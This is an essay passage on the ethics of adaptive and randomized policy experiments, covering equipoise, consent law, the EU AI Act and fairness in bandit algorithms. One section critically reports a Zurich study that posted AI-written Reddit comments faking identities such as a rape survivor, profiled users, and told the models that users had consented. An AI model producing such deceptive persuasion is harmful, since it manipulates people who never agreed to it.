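Consequentialists would judge the trial by its results. Ravallion thinks an evaluator may knowingly withhold help from some people who need it, and give it to others who don't, if the expected benefits of the knowledge justify this. He doesn't think they always do. One study in Delhi offered randomly chosen people an incentive to get a driving licence quickly. The researchers expected them to pay a bribe instead of learning to drive. The study put more unsafe drivers on the road to prove that corruption has real effects, though Ravallion wasn't aware that anyone doubted this.

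The employment office's trial easily passes this test, with an expected loss of four placements and an expected gain of 354. But a study that had to leave all 200 people without work to learn the same thing would also pass, because it would lose 60 placements and still gain far more. The totals alone don't explain why only the first study seems defensible.

MacKay's first response to the complaint that his conditions would prevent useful research is "tough". He argues that an agency may not treat people unjustly merely because it would learn something valuable. But he allows that a large enough benefit could outweigh a minor unfairness. He expects such cases to be uncommon and wants a rigorous justification for each, because most policy trials enrol disadvantaged people with little political influence.

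On this view, the size of each person's loss matters in its own right. A loss of two percentage points might be minor for someone who can return to the office next month, but not for someone about to lose her home.

### Twelve newborns and an urn

Medicine has also had to deal with trials that change patients' odds of getting each treatment as results come in. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Thompson devised his rule out of concern about "sacrificing patients" to the worse treatment.

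The most notorious example is a trial at the University of Michigan, published in 1985. In newborns with severe breathing failure, it compared standard care with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers chose each infant's treatment by drawing a ball at random from an imaginary urn, which began with one ball for each treatment. If an infant survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received; if it died, they added one for the other treatment. The first infant received ECMO and lived, and the second received standard care and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for standard care, so the next infant had a three-in-four chance of ECMO. By the end, eleven infants had received ECMO, all of whom survived, and one had received standard care.

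The method did what its designers wanted, since it exposed just one infant to the treatment that did worse. But one death is weak evidence, because if exactly one of the twelve infants was going to die whatever its treatment, there was a one-in-twelve chance that it would be the one on standard care. According to *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*, opponents of changing the odds of assignment during a trial still cite this "much criticized" example. Many doctors remained unconvinced about ECMO, and researchers in Britain later randomized 185 more newborns. Of the 92 who received standard care, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 who were referred for ECMO. A trial that gives few patients the worse treatment can therefore leave enough doubt that more patients receive it in a later trial.

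Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, argue that changing the odds of assignment as results come in has no real ethical advantage when a trial compares only two treatments. They describe equal odds as the most efficient scheme, so unequal odds generally require more patients for the same precision. For example, a trial with 100 people in each group is about as precise as one with 200 in the first and 67 in the second. The uneven trial puts 33 fewer people in the second group, but it needs 267 participants instead of 200, and everyone outside the trial waits longer for the answer.

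Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, adds that the trial's larger size can lead to more people receiving the worse treatment in total, even though their share is smaller. As the example shows, this would not happen with odds fixed at three to one, but odds that change during a trial are less predictable. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) also criticise the method in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*. It gives people better treatment only on average, and a few lucky early results can push the odds towards the worse treatment.

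Another objection is that people's odds of getting the better treatment depend on when they arrive. The first patients gain nothing from the method because it has no results to use yet, while some of the last receive a treatment despite clear evidence against it. Patients might wait for better odds, but Sim, citing Hey and Kimmelman, points out that the sickest can't safely wait. A jobseeker whose savings are about to run out has the same problem.

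### Does learning destroy equipoise?

Critics also argue that changing the odds during a trial is inconsistent with the reason for randomizing. The trial begins in equipoise, when it is uncertain which treatment is better. If the first results favour A, the researchers change the odds because they now think A is better, yet they still give some patients B. The statistician Richard Royall, whom Sim quotes, held that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the chance of B must give the next patient A "with certainty". Sim agrees that changing the odds is only a partial response to the loss of equipoise. It can be defended by the total benefit to patients, but not by what is best for each one.

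The philosopher Alex London argues that a few results need not end equipoise. Early evidence may favour A and still be too weak to change every responsible expert's recommendation. If a patient could properly receive B from a doctor who believes in it, a trial can't wrong him by giving him B with some probability. London compares the odds of being assigned each treatment to the chance that a patient in an ideal health system would meet a doctor who favours it. As evidence for A accumulates, fewer doctors favour B, so the odds of being assigned B should fall too.

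The dispute continues. In 2026 the statistician Colin Begg called moving odds "explicitly unethical". *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), a reply whose authors include London, answers that equipoise has never required experts to be evenly divided. It argues that if 40% of them prefer B and may give it to their own patients, randomizing a patient to B can't be unethical. The article that started the exchange, *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), asks researchers to justify either method for the trial at hand. It points out that fixed trials can fail too. If the designers misjudge how much results will vary, the trial may expose participants to risk without producing an answer.

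London's argument shows that unequal odds can be fair, and I think it succeeds as far as it goes.

 But it works only where there are real experts who would choose B for this person.

### The experts or the estimate?

Equipoise can justify a good deal more exploration if it is defined as disagreement among experts than if it is defined by the exploring system's own estimate. Under the second definition, it can justify exploration only when the system estimates that two options are equally good.

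The estimate for programme B is not enough on its own to decide whether random assignment is fair. B has an even chance of being the better programme, which satisfies Fried's standard as his commentators read it. But its expected placement rate is two points lower than A's, so an office that cares about this jobseeker's prospects would choose A.

The system would also store the same 28% whether experts disagreed about B or all shared the same uncertainty. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that B is the better programme, and another thinks there is a 10% chance. The first expects B to place 34.4% of people and would send the woman there, while the second expects 21.6% and would not. Their average is 28%. If both are reasonable, there is equipoise, and the office can tell her that a competent adviser would have chosen B for her. But if every expert independently arrives at 28%,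 they would all recommend A despite their uncertainty about B.

Expert disagreement also lasts longer than a tie in the system's estimates. If the first person to finish B finds work, B's expected rate rises from 28% to 30.3% and overtakes A's. If she doesn't, it falls to 27.1%. No sensible expert would change programmes because of one jobseeker. If B's true placement rate is 20%, the optimistic expert would need about 28 typical results to stop favouring it. If the rate is 36%, the sceptic would need about 40 to be persuaded.

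That is still far fewer than the 200 results the office wants. But if results take three months and the office sees 1,000 jobseekers a month, it can enrol all 200 before the first result arrives, so the experts still disagree when each person is assigned. A system that keeps exploring all year can't be defended this way, because it assigns people to B after seeing how earlier participants fared.

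The office has good reasons not to leave the judgement to the system. The system's estimate depends on its designer's assumptions, and a designer who assumes great uncertainty about every option can make almost any experiment look balanced. The data may also be misleading, for example if one programme happens to enrol more people in summer. Experts can notice such problems, and the office can ask them to explain their views.

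But experts shouldn't ignore the estimate either. If they see the results, find nothing wrong with them and still favour B out of habit, their disagreement is no longer reasonable. They may also disagree only about the average jobseeker. If B trains people for warehouse work and the system predicts that a man with a back injury has a 10% chance of getting a job through B, a dispute about B's overall placement rate doesn't make it fair to assign him to it. A caseworker may also know about an injury that the system has no record of, which is Ravallion's point about local knowledge.

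Many of a learning system's choices, such as which of two reminder letters to send to a jobseeker, are too small for any expert to have a view on. The office therefore can't justify random assignment by appealing to professional disagreement. It has to rely on MacKay's concession that a large benefit can outweigh a minor unfairness, and show that the possible loss to each person is small.

That justification weakens as the system learns. Once the results show that B is the worse programme, the next person the office sends there loses ten percentage points instead of two, and the office learns almost nothing from the assignment.

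## Must people consent?

The office could ask people for their consent. If the woman in the queue agrees to take a 28% chance of a job instead of 30%, knowing why, she can hardly complain afterwards that the office used her. Doctors may not normally experiment on patients without asking them. People disagree much more about whether the same rule binds an employment office or a company.

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors and officials for experiments on prisoners. The judgment listed ten principles for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential."

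The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, made consent part of human rights law. Article 7 bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and adds that "no one shall be subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". A trial of two job programmes is a scientific experiment in the ordinary sense. But the sentence opens with "In particular", which ties it to the ban on inhuman treatment, and its drafters were thinking of the experiments in Nazi camps. Article 7 therefore probably doesn't cover a loss of two percentage points. A jobseeker would have a better argument if the office cut off benefits to see how people coped.

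The three principles that Bird and colleagues borrowed from research ethics come from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. The first, respect for persons, is the basis for requiring consent. According to MacKay's (2023) summary of the report in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, people give informed consent only if researchers tell them what matters about the study, they understand it, and they agree without coercion or undue influence. A jobseeker who thinks she will lose her benefits for refusing has not consented in this sense, even if she agrees to take part.

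The Common Rule, a regulation shared by many American federal agencies, turned these ideas into law for research that the agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An office that only wants to know whether B works for its own jobseekers can say it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. If it plans to publish the results for other offices, the same lottery among the same 200 people probably does count as research. The jobseekers bear the same loss either way, but the public learns less from the version that escapes the rule. A bandit algorithm escapes it particularly easily, because its operator may only want to improve the next person's odds and not to produce any findings.

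### Georgia's two-dollar charge

In 1975 Georgia asked the federal government for permission to charge Medicaid patients for some care that was free by law. The state wanted to see whether charging $2 for a doctor's visit and up to $25 for a hospital stay would discourage people from seeking care they hardly needed. It relied on the same power to waive federal rules that New York had used in *Aguayo*. According to *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments*, a court had let a similar experiment in California continue because the responsible federal secretary had judged it useful.

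Georgia's patients lost on that point too, but they also relied on the federal health department's own regulations, which required a review board to examine any project involving human subjects and required consent from those at risk. The department accepted that Georgia's surveys of patients needed review, because the questions might cause shame or embarrassment. It denied that the charges themselves involved human subjects, because the burden was only financial.

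In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found that this distinction "defies logic". A poor family might go without food or necessary treatment to pay the charge. The department's own expert had defined a human subject as someone "who is deliberately and personally imposed upon", and the court thought the charges imposed on people in this way. It gave Georgia 45 days to submit the charges to a review board.

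The regulations required patients' consent only if the board found them at risk of physical, psychological or social injury, so the court did not say that every patient had to consent. The department objected that a consent requirement would end all experiments with lower benefits. The court replied that a state could offer incentives to get enough volunteers for a sample.

In 1983 the department exempted experiments with public benefit programmes from its regulations, and the exemption is now part of the Common Rule. It covers federally run, funded or approved projects that examine such programmes, including changes in how people obtain benefits and how much they receive. The agency must publish a list of these projects before they start, but the Common Rule no longer requires it to get consent from the people affected. The *Crane* court's reasoning about what the charges did to people still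 seems right, because the exemption changed only which experiments the regulations cover.

### A vote but not a veto

Ontario asked people for consent before enrolling them in its basic income trial, though its legislature could have introduced a basic income for the whole province without asking each resident. In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti ask why a trial should need individual consent when a law does not.

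They start from the view that consent mainly serves to waive a right of control. A surgeon needs a patient's consent because the patient has authority over her own body. Nobody has that kind of authority over welfare policy. Citizens may vote and protest, but those who object to a sales tax still have to pay it. MacKay and Chakrabarti conclude that a government experiment can do without consent if it meets two conditions:

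1. The institution that runs or authorizes it has a right to rule over that area of policy.
2. Collecting the data does not infringe the participants' rights over their own lives.

An office that already records who finds work can use those records, but it needs permission to take blood samples or ask how a family spends its money, even if people can't refuse the policy itself. An agency that lacks the power to adopt a policy probably can't test it on people without authorization from a body that has that power.

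Tennessee's trial of small school classes, which began in 1985, meets both conditions. The legislature had authority over class sizes, and the schools collected much the same data as usual, so MacKay and Chakrabarti see no problem in assigning pupils at random without asking their parents. The Massachusetts trial that subsidized fruit and vegetables also meets them. Its organizers notified participants several times, but four to six months later only 62% of the households said they had heard of it. A malaria trial in Pakistan is harder to justify. Teams sprayed insecticide inside people's homes after village elders agreed, but they didn't ask each household. MacKay and Chakrabarti doubt that this was a minor intrusion, and they leave open whether a government has the right to do it.

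MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that governments may use their power to produce knowledge because they need knowledge in order to help people. They answer the objection that this burdens today's residents for the sake of future ones by pointing out that a carbon tax does too. But a carbon tax applies to everyone who burns fuel, while the office picks 200 people. MacKay and Chakrabarti rely on the principle of policy equipoise to address that inequality, so their argument about consent cannot justify the trial by itself.

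They also assume at first that officials assess risks properly and treat people fairly. They would add a third condition to any regulations, because real officials don't always do so. The condition is that asking for consent must be impracticable, either because it costs too much or because it would spoil the results. The employment office could easily ask 200 people at the counter, so it would have to show that asking would spoil the results.

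MacKay thinks that an agency must inform the people affected, hear their concerns and respond to them, even when it may experiment without their consent. A system that explores without the public's knowledge does not meet this requirement, however small the losses.

### The advantage of the existing policy

Abramowicz and colleagues object to consent rules for a different reason: such rules let a state test more lenient policies but not stricter ones, which they call a "one-way ratchet". Suppose the law allows a state to choose either of two speed limits. Many drivers would volunteer for permission to go ten miles an hour faster, but few would volunteer to go slower. The state could get around this by imposing the lower limit on everyone and then inviting volunteers to try the higher one. The consent rule would then have encouraged a larger and harsher change than the experiment it prevented.

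Whether the employment office needs consent would depend on which programme opened first. If B were the established programme, it would need consent to send anyone to A.

This is a good argument against treating consent as an absolute requirement, but favouring the existing policy can be justified, because people plan their lives around the benefits they have. A family that has budgeted for free medical care loses something when the state starts to charge for it, and a consent rule protects such families from tests they have little political power to resist. The case for protection is weaker with A and B, since a new jobseeker has made no plans that depend on either programme.

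A Kantian would object that the office treats the woman in B merely as a means to knowledge. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that a government does much the same when it adopts a doubtful policy for everyone because the policy might work, and nobody thinks the government needs everyone's consent. They add that patent and securities laws are also partly justified by the information they produce.

The reply shows that a government may impose a burden partly in order to learn, but not that the office is treating this particular woman with respect. The office has a better answer to the Kantian if B is a reasonable programme and the office tells her why she is there and listens to her objections. The Kantian has a strong case if the office keeps the trial secret because she might refuse.

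The political scientist Macartan Humphreys is more concerned with who takes responsibility. When researchers work with a government or charity, they may agree that the partner is responsible for what happens to people and the researchers for the data. Humphreys thinks this can be reasonable, for example when the partner would have acted anyway. But it becomes an excuse if the partner depends on the researchers for money or expertise, or has poor ethical standards. He also worries about researchers from wealthy institutions who experiment on poor populations to answer questions those populations have little interest in.

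An employment office appears to meet MacKay and Chakrabarti's first condition, because it has the legal authority to choose between A and B. But if it lets a supplier choose the settings of an exploring system, it relies on a company that has no right to rule over anyone.

Humphreys also points out that an experiment may harm people who aren't its subjects. In his example, community groups put up street lights to see whether crime falls, and criminals retaliate against the groups. Likewise, a prisoner's consent to early release doesn't make the risk to strangers acceptable.

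### What may a company do without asking?

A company has no right to rule over its customers, so it can't use MacKay and Chakrabarti's main argument. MacKay thinks that private organizations may need consent both for what they do to people and for the data they collect, but that they can sometimes proceed without it if the infringement is minor, the knowledge is valuable enough and there is a strong reason not to ask.

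But customers don't have a right to control every business decision. MacKay and Chakrabarti build on work by Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller, who argue that a hospital may compare two disinfectant soaps without asking its patients, because the choice of soap belongs to the hospital. A bank's lending rule seems similar, since applicants have no right to control whom the bank lends to and nobody has to accept a loan. But if the bank expects a particular borrower to default, it should tell her so, because she has agreed to borrow money, not to help the bank find out whether people like her can repay.

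Experiments on what people feel or believe are harder to compare with a choice of soap. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, leaving out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 0.1% fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones.

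The article said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. They had not done so by the standards of the Belmont Report, because nobody told them about the experiment or gave them a chance to refuse. Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but its review board did not examine the experiment because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published a statement of concern, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Humphreys worries about this division of responsibility. The average effect was tiny, but it is a poor guide to how a week of gloomier posts affects someone who is already depressed.

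Researchers at the University of Zurich went further on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI models, against the forum's rules and without revealing that AI had written them. Some comments falsely presented the writer as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Their instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

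The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

The researchers had argued that a realistic test required people not to know. That may be true, but it shows only that asking for consent was impracticable. Lying to people about a personal trauma and profiling them without permission are not minor infringements. The question could also have been studied another way. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were by having them answer old posts from the same forum and paying people to rate the replies.

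### Europe's rule for tests before launch

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for some tests of high-risk AI systems in real conditions. The rule covers only tests done before a system is in regular use and outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. High-risk systems include many that select job applicants, assess people's credit or decide who gets public benefits.

Under *Article 60*, the people involved must have given informed consent, and the testers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. People may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and may ask the testers to delete their data. Withdrawing does not affect anything the testers have already done (*Article 60*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Article 61* also requires testers to explain how to request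 a reversal and to give each person a copy of the dated consent.

Police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people involved, and the testers must delete those people's personal data afterwards. This exception is narrow and would not cover a test that led officers to search someone they would otherwise have left alone.

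The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, widened the scope for such tests. Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and member states may allow similar tests for cars and aircraft. Article 61 did not change and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*. The main duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

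An exploring system may do most of its learning after launch, when Article 60 no longer applies. An office that tries out a new system on 200 people before launch has to ask each of them for consent. Once the system is in service, these provisions do not require the office to ask before the system sends thousands of people to B, though data protection law may still impose limits. It is also unclear whether Article 60 would cover an office that used a well-tested system to compare two programmes, because the office would be testing the programmes and not the system.

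Reversibility also protects people less than it seems to. The office can move the woman from B to A, but it can't give her back three months. A bank can write off a loan, but that doesn't undo the late notices and the stress.

### Consent when the options keep changing

With fixed odds, the office can describe the whole trial in a sentence. With adaptive assignment, it can tell a jobseeker her chance of going to B today, which is enough if it makes only one decision about her. But a benefits agency that makes a new decision about the same person every week can't tell her everything she would be consenting to, because it doesn't know next month's odds and may add options that don't exist yet.

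Humphreys describes several substitutes. People could agree in advance to a set of possible experiments, ideally knowing the probability of each. But someone may accept the whole set only because she hopes for its best option, and would have refused the one she gets. An agency could reduce this problem by promising never to use an option it expects to be more than, say, three points worse without asking again first. It could also ask a sample of similar people whether they would agree, or ask participants afterwards whether it may use their data, though asking afterwards gives them no control over what has already happened to them.

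Honest information also makes people less willing to take part. Abramowicz and colleagues cite medical research showing that patients become more reluctant to accept random assignment as they learn about early results, and that trials routinely withhold the best current information to keep them enrolled. This reluctance could be useful. If the office told every jobseeker its latest estimates, hardly anyone would agree to B once the results were clearly bad, when there is little left to learn. But some people would also refuse at the start, when B is only two points behind and the trial is most valuable.

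The office needs only 200 volunteers out of 12,000 jobseekers, so a high refusal rate wouldn't necessarily stop the experiment. The greater danger is that the people who agree differ from those who don't. Finland gave this reason for making its basic income trial compulsory.

Suppose that 40% of jobseekers are well qualified. Programme A finds work for 45% of them and 20% of everyone else, or 30% overall, and programme B has the same success rate for each group. The office assigns 200 people to B at random but lets them switch to A, and all the well-qualified ones switch. Only 20% of those who stay in B find work, so B looks ten percentage points worse than A, although the programmes are equally good. A bandit algorithm that compares running averages would then assign fewer people to B.

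Statisticians can avoid this mistake by counting people in the group to which the lottery assigned them, even if they switched. In this example, both groups then have a placement rate of 30%. If B raised the chances of those who stayed from 20% to 30%, the rate for the group assigned to B would be 36%. Dividing the six-point difference by the 60% who stayed, as in the comparison of caseworkers, gives their gain of ten points. But the office needs almost three times as many people to detect a difference of six points as one of ten, and it still doesn't know how B would work for the well qualified.

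If the office asks for consent before the lottery, it can assign only volunteers, which avoids switching. The comparison is fair, but the result may not hold for people who would have refused.

A right to have data deleted can cause a similar error. If 72 of the 200 people in B find work, its placement rate is 36%. If 40 of the other 128 then withdraw and have their records deleted, the rate appears to be 45%. The office can respect their choice and still guard against this error by reporting how many people withdrew.

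### Can a system persuade people to explore?

Kremer, Mansour and Perry proposed another approach in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014). In their model, people arrive one after another, choose freely and care only about their own results. A planner sees the results of all earlier choices and recommends an option to each newcomer without revealing the data. They show that a well-designed recommendation rule can get people to explore. Only a limited number have to explore, so the average result in a large population comes close to what the planner could achieve by giving orders.

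For example, suppose A has just been redesigned. Jobseekers know that A places either 25% or 33% of people and B either 20% or 36%, with both rates equally likely in each case. A's expected rate is slightly higher, at 29% against 28%. The office has seen A's results. If it published a rate of 33%, nobody would try B, even though B's rate might be 36%.

Instead, the office keeps the results private. If A's rate is 25%, it recommends B to everyone. If A's rate is 33%, it recommends B to half of the jobseekers, chosen at random, and A to the rest. A jobseeker who is told "B" doesn't know A's rate, but 25% is now twice as likely as 33%. She therefore expects A to place about 27.7% of people. B's rate of 28% is slightly better, so she follows the advice, and the office learns about B.

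Her choice is voluntary but not informed, even if the office publishes the rule it uses. When A's rate is 33%, the office gets her to choose an option that it expects to be five points worse for her, and she would refuse if she knew what it knows. That may be acceptable on a restaurant website whose users know that some suggestions are experiments. It is harder to defend at a public office, where people take a recommendation as advice about what is best for them. The method also stops working if jobseekers can find out the results from each other or through a freedom-of-information request.

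It would not help with the original programmes anyway, because everyone there already knows that A places 30% and there are no hidden results that might make B look better. To get its first participants in B, the office can ask for volunteers, pay people to take part, or send people there without their consent.

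## Who bears the cost of exploration?

The first 200 participants in B bear the burden of the trial, however the office finds them, and other people get most of the benefit. Each of the 200 has a 28% chance of finding work. Once the office knows which programme is better, later participants have a 36% chance if it is B and a 30% chance if it is A, or 33% on average. The woman sent to B therefore has a five-percentage-point lower chance of finding work than someone just like her who arrives after the trial. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, since the system passes over the option that looks best only to benefit future users.

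### Arriving too early

Three of those five points come from progress. The office could not have given them to her, because nobody knew which programme was better when she came. The office chose to impose the loss of the other two.

The dispute over adaptive trials, in which patients' odds of getting the better treatment depend on when they enrol, is about this difference. Christopher Palmer, whom Sim quotes, replies to critics that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides when a patient falls ill, but researchers decide how a trial distributes its benefits, so they have to justify that distribution. At the employment office, Palmer's reply applies to the three points and Sim's answer to the two.

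One could also defend the trial on the grounds that its procedure is fair. John Rawls called a procedure purely just if there is no separate standard for judging its outcome, as with a fair bet. An adaptive trial sets everyone's odds by the same rule, using the evidence available at the time, so on this view the early patients have no complaint. Sim doubts that a shared rule is enough when it gives patients such different prospects.

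Whether the trial is acceptable also depends on how much weight the worst-off person gets. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, score a system by a generalized average

M = [(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Tᵖ) / T]^(1/p)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the results that each person could expect and p sets the weight. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls below zero, low values count for more, until in the limit only the lowest one matters.

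By the office's own expectations, sending everyone to A scores 30% at any p. A trial on the first 200 people scores 32.9% at p = 1 and almost exactly the same at p = −1. The trial scores higher until p falls to about −59, where the 28% for the first 200 begins to outweigh the gain to everyone else. Someone who rejects this trial because of its effect on early arrivals must therefore give the worst-off nearly absolute priority. If early arrivals stood to lose more, a much weaker priority would be enough to reject it.

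Protecting early arrivals becomes harder as the number of untested options grows. Ignoring logarithmic terms, Sarkar and colleagues prove that for p below −1 the smallest achievable shortfall is of order √(k^|p| / T), where k is the number of options, compared with √(k / T) for ordinary regret. With ten options and p = −2, a system needs roughly ten times as many people to bring the shortfall down to the level of ordinary regret. Their proof uses a case in which one option helps and all the others do nothing, so early arrivals have little chance of benefiting. Their algorithm first finds an option that certainly does some good, then pairs each risky trial with a use of that option. The employment office already has such an option in programme A. According to *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025), no method can protect the worst-off completely, as one would expect, because the first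 person arrives before the system has learned anything.

When a system serves the same people repeatedly, it can spread the burden of exploration by varying who goes first. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) models services such as navigation apps, which use one user's experience to help the next. In its simplest example, there are two options, and each gets a new random value between 0 and 1 every day. The first user tries one option and gets 1/2 on average. The second user gets the same option if it was worth at least 1/2 and the other option if it wasn't, which gives an average of 5/8. If the same person always goes first, she will have about 12.5 less than the other user after 100 days. If the order is random each day, the typical gap is only about 2.3. A benefits agency that makes weekly decisions about the same people could share exploration among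 them in this way, but a jobseeker who comes only once can't make up the loss on a later visit.

### Small groups and uncertain estimates

A greedy system may neglect a small group, as in Komiyama and Noda's hiring market, while an exploring system can select its members too often. *Signed Exposure* (2026), which studies how to distribute algorithmic attention that can harm people, notes that an exploring system selects people because it is uncertain about them.

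An exploration bonus helps a job applicant but can get a taxpayer audited. A UCB system may select someone from a rarely audited group ahead of people with a higher estimated probability of having underpaid.

Members of small groups can also bear more of the burden even when the system applies the same rule to everyone, because the number of trials needed to learn something hardly depends on group size. Suppose that 600 of the office's 12,000 jobseekers don't speak the local language well, and that B may work differently for them. To find out, the office needs about 200 people from each group, which is one in 57 of the fluent speakers and one in three of the others.

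*Signed Exposure* finds that a system can learn how to equalize the burden between groups with negligible loss. Deciding what to equalize is harder. If the office tested B on the same proportion of each group, it would test only ten or eleven of the 600 and learn almost nothing about whether B works for them.

### When a majority's data hurt a minority

More data from other people can also make a minority worse off. In an example by Raghavan and colleagues, an app directs drivers over one of two bridges to the same destination. Out of every 10,000 drivers, 9,500 belong to the majority and can use only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can use only the bottom bridge, and the other 25 can use either.

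If the app learns from everyone, it soon has much more data on the top bridge than on the bottom one, so a UCB system will tend to send the minority of 25 over the bottom bridge to learn more. If it learned only from the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two outcomes, because the bridges are too similar to tell from the data which is faster.

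That similarity also limits the harm. In the example, the bridges' average results differ by 1/√T, or 0.01 for 10,000 drivers, so sending all 25 the wrong way lowers their combined result by 0.25. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, object that the example depends on choosing a new, smaller difference for each longer run. They show that if the difference stays fixed and the system runs long enough, the majority's presence can only help. Raghavan and colleagues themselves find that the harm nearly vanishes under a greedy algorithm when people's circumstances are diverse enough. The example shows that more data doesn't always help everyone, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

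### Learning from someone else's losses

A second employment office in the next town could wait for the first one's results and adopt the better programme without losing any placements to experimentation. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) calculates how large this advantage can be. It measures regret, the total loss from not always choosing the best option. When a decision-maker learns alone, regret grows at least with the logarithm of the number of decisions. At that minimum rate, it roughly doubles between the thousandth decision and the millionth. The regret of a free rider who watches a competent learner never exceeds a fixed limit, however many decisions they make.

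The free rider may not need to see the results. A learner whose average loss shrinks towards zero must eventually choose the best option most of the time, so the free rider can count the learner's choices and copy the most common one. Jung and colleagues mention paid services that let advertisers monitor where their competitors advertise. Copying is harder when each party values the options differently. In one model of this case, the free rider needs to know the others' circumstances and results, and its own circumstances must resemble some combination of theirs.

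The second office does not harm the 200 people in the first town by copying the result, since their losses would be the same if nobody copied it. But if every office waits for another to go first, nobody tests B. And if the poorest town always goes first because its existing programme is the weakest, its residents bear the losses from testing while richer towns use the results without bearing those losses.

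### Dividing the burden between two groups

Baek and Farias show that systems designed to minimize total regret produce this pattern by themselves. Their simplest example has two groups and three options, and we can set it in two districts of equal size, North and South. Both districts can use an online course. North also has a workshop, and South has an apprenticeship scheme. On a common scale, the course is worth 0, the workshop 0.5 and the apprenticeship 0.7, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The office knows the value of the local programmes but not of the course.

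To rule out a worse option, a good system needs about

2 log T / (gap)²

trials, where the gap is the difference from the group's best option. With 3,000 jobseekers, North needs about 64 trials of the course and loses 0.5 on each, or 32 in total. South has a larger gap and needs only 33 trials, at a loss of 0.7 each, or 23 in total.

If the districts share their results, North's 64 trials are enough for both. The total loss is smallest when North does them all, because each trial loses less there. North then loses as much as it would have alone, and South loses nothing. Baek and Farias prove that in the long run, under any policy with the lowest possible total regret, the group with the poorest best option loses as much as it would have alone. A version of UCB produces this result without anyone intending it. The uncertainty bonus raises the course's score until it passes North's 0.5, and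 the system sends someone from North. The new result shrinks the bonus before the score can reach South's 0.7.

One proposal is to divide the trials by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains over learning alone. John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only solution that meets four conditions. First, no group could gain more without another losing. Second, groups in identical positions gain equally. Third, changing the units in which a group measures its gains does not affect the outcome. Fourth, removing an option that would not have been chosen does not affect it either. If South does a share s of the 64 trials, North gains 32s and South gains 23 − 45s. The product is largest when s is about a quarter, so South does 16 trials and North does 48.

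| How the districts explore | North's loss | South's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each learns alone | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Lowest total loss | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off district | 19 | 19 | 37 |

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the share of the gain from cooperation that a fairer division gives up. It is about 14% in this example under these long-run formulas. When they simulated the example with 3,000 arrivals, the price was 6.5% and total regret rose by 4.7%. The median price was 7% in randomly generated problems with three groups. In problems constructed to make sharing difficult, it was 33%, and it rose to 52% with 50 groups.

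They also applied the method to three racial groups in data on 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold. Under the policy with the lowest total regret, one group gained 7.6 from shared learning, while another gained 69.2. The Nash solution changed these gains to 24.6 and 49.4 and reduced the total by 0.8%. These figures were calculated from a model fitted to the records, and no patient received a different dose.

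The last row of the table applies a stricter aim from *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025), which is to minimize the regret of whichever group loses most. The paper finds that cooperation helps most when many groups share the same options. It doesn't help groups that share no options, but when four groups share all of them, the guaranteed limit on each group's regret is about half what it would be if it explored alone.

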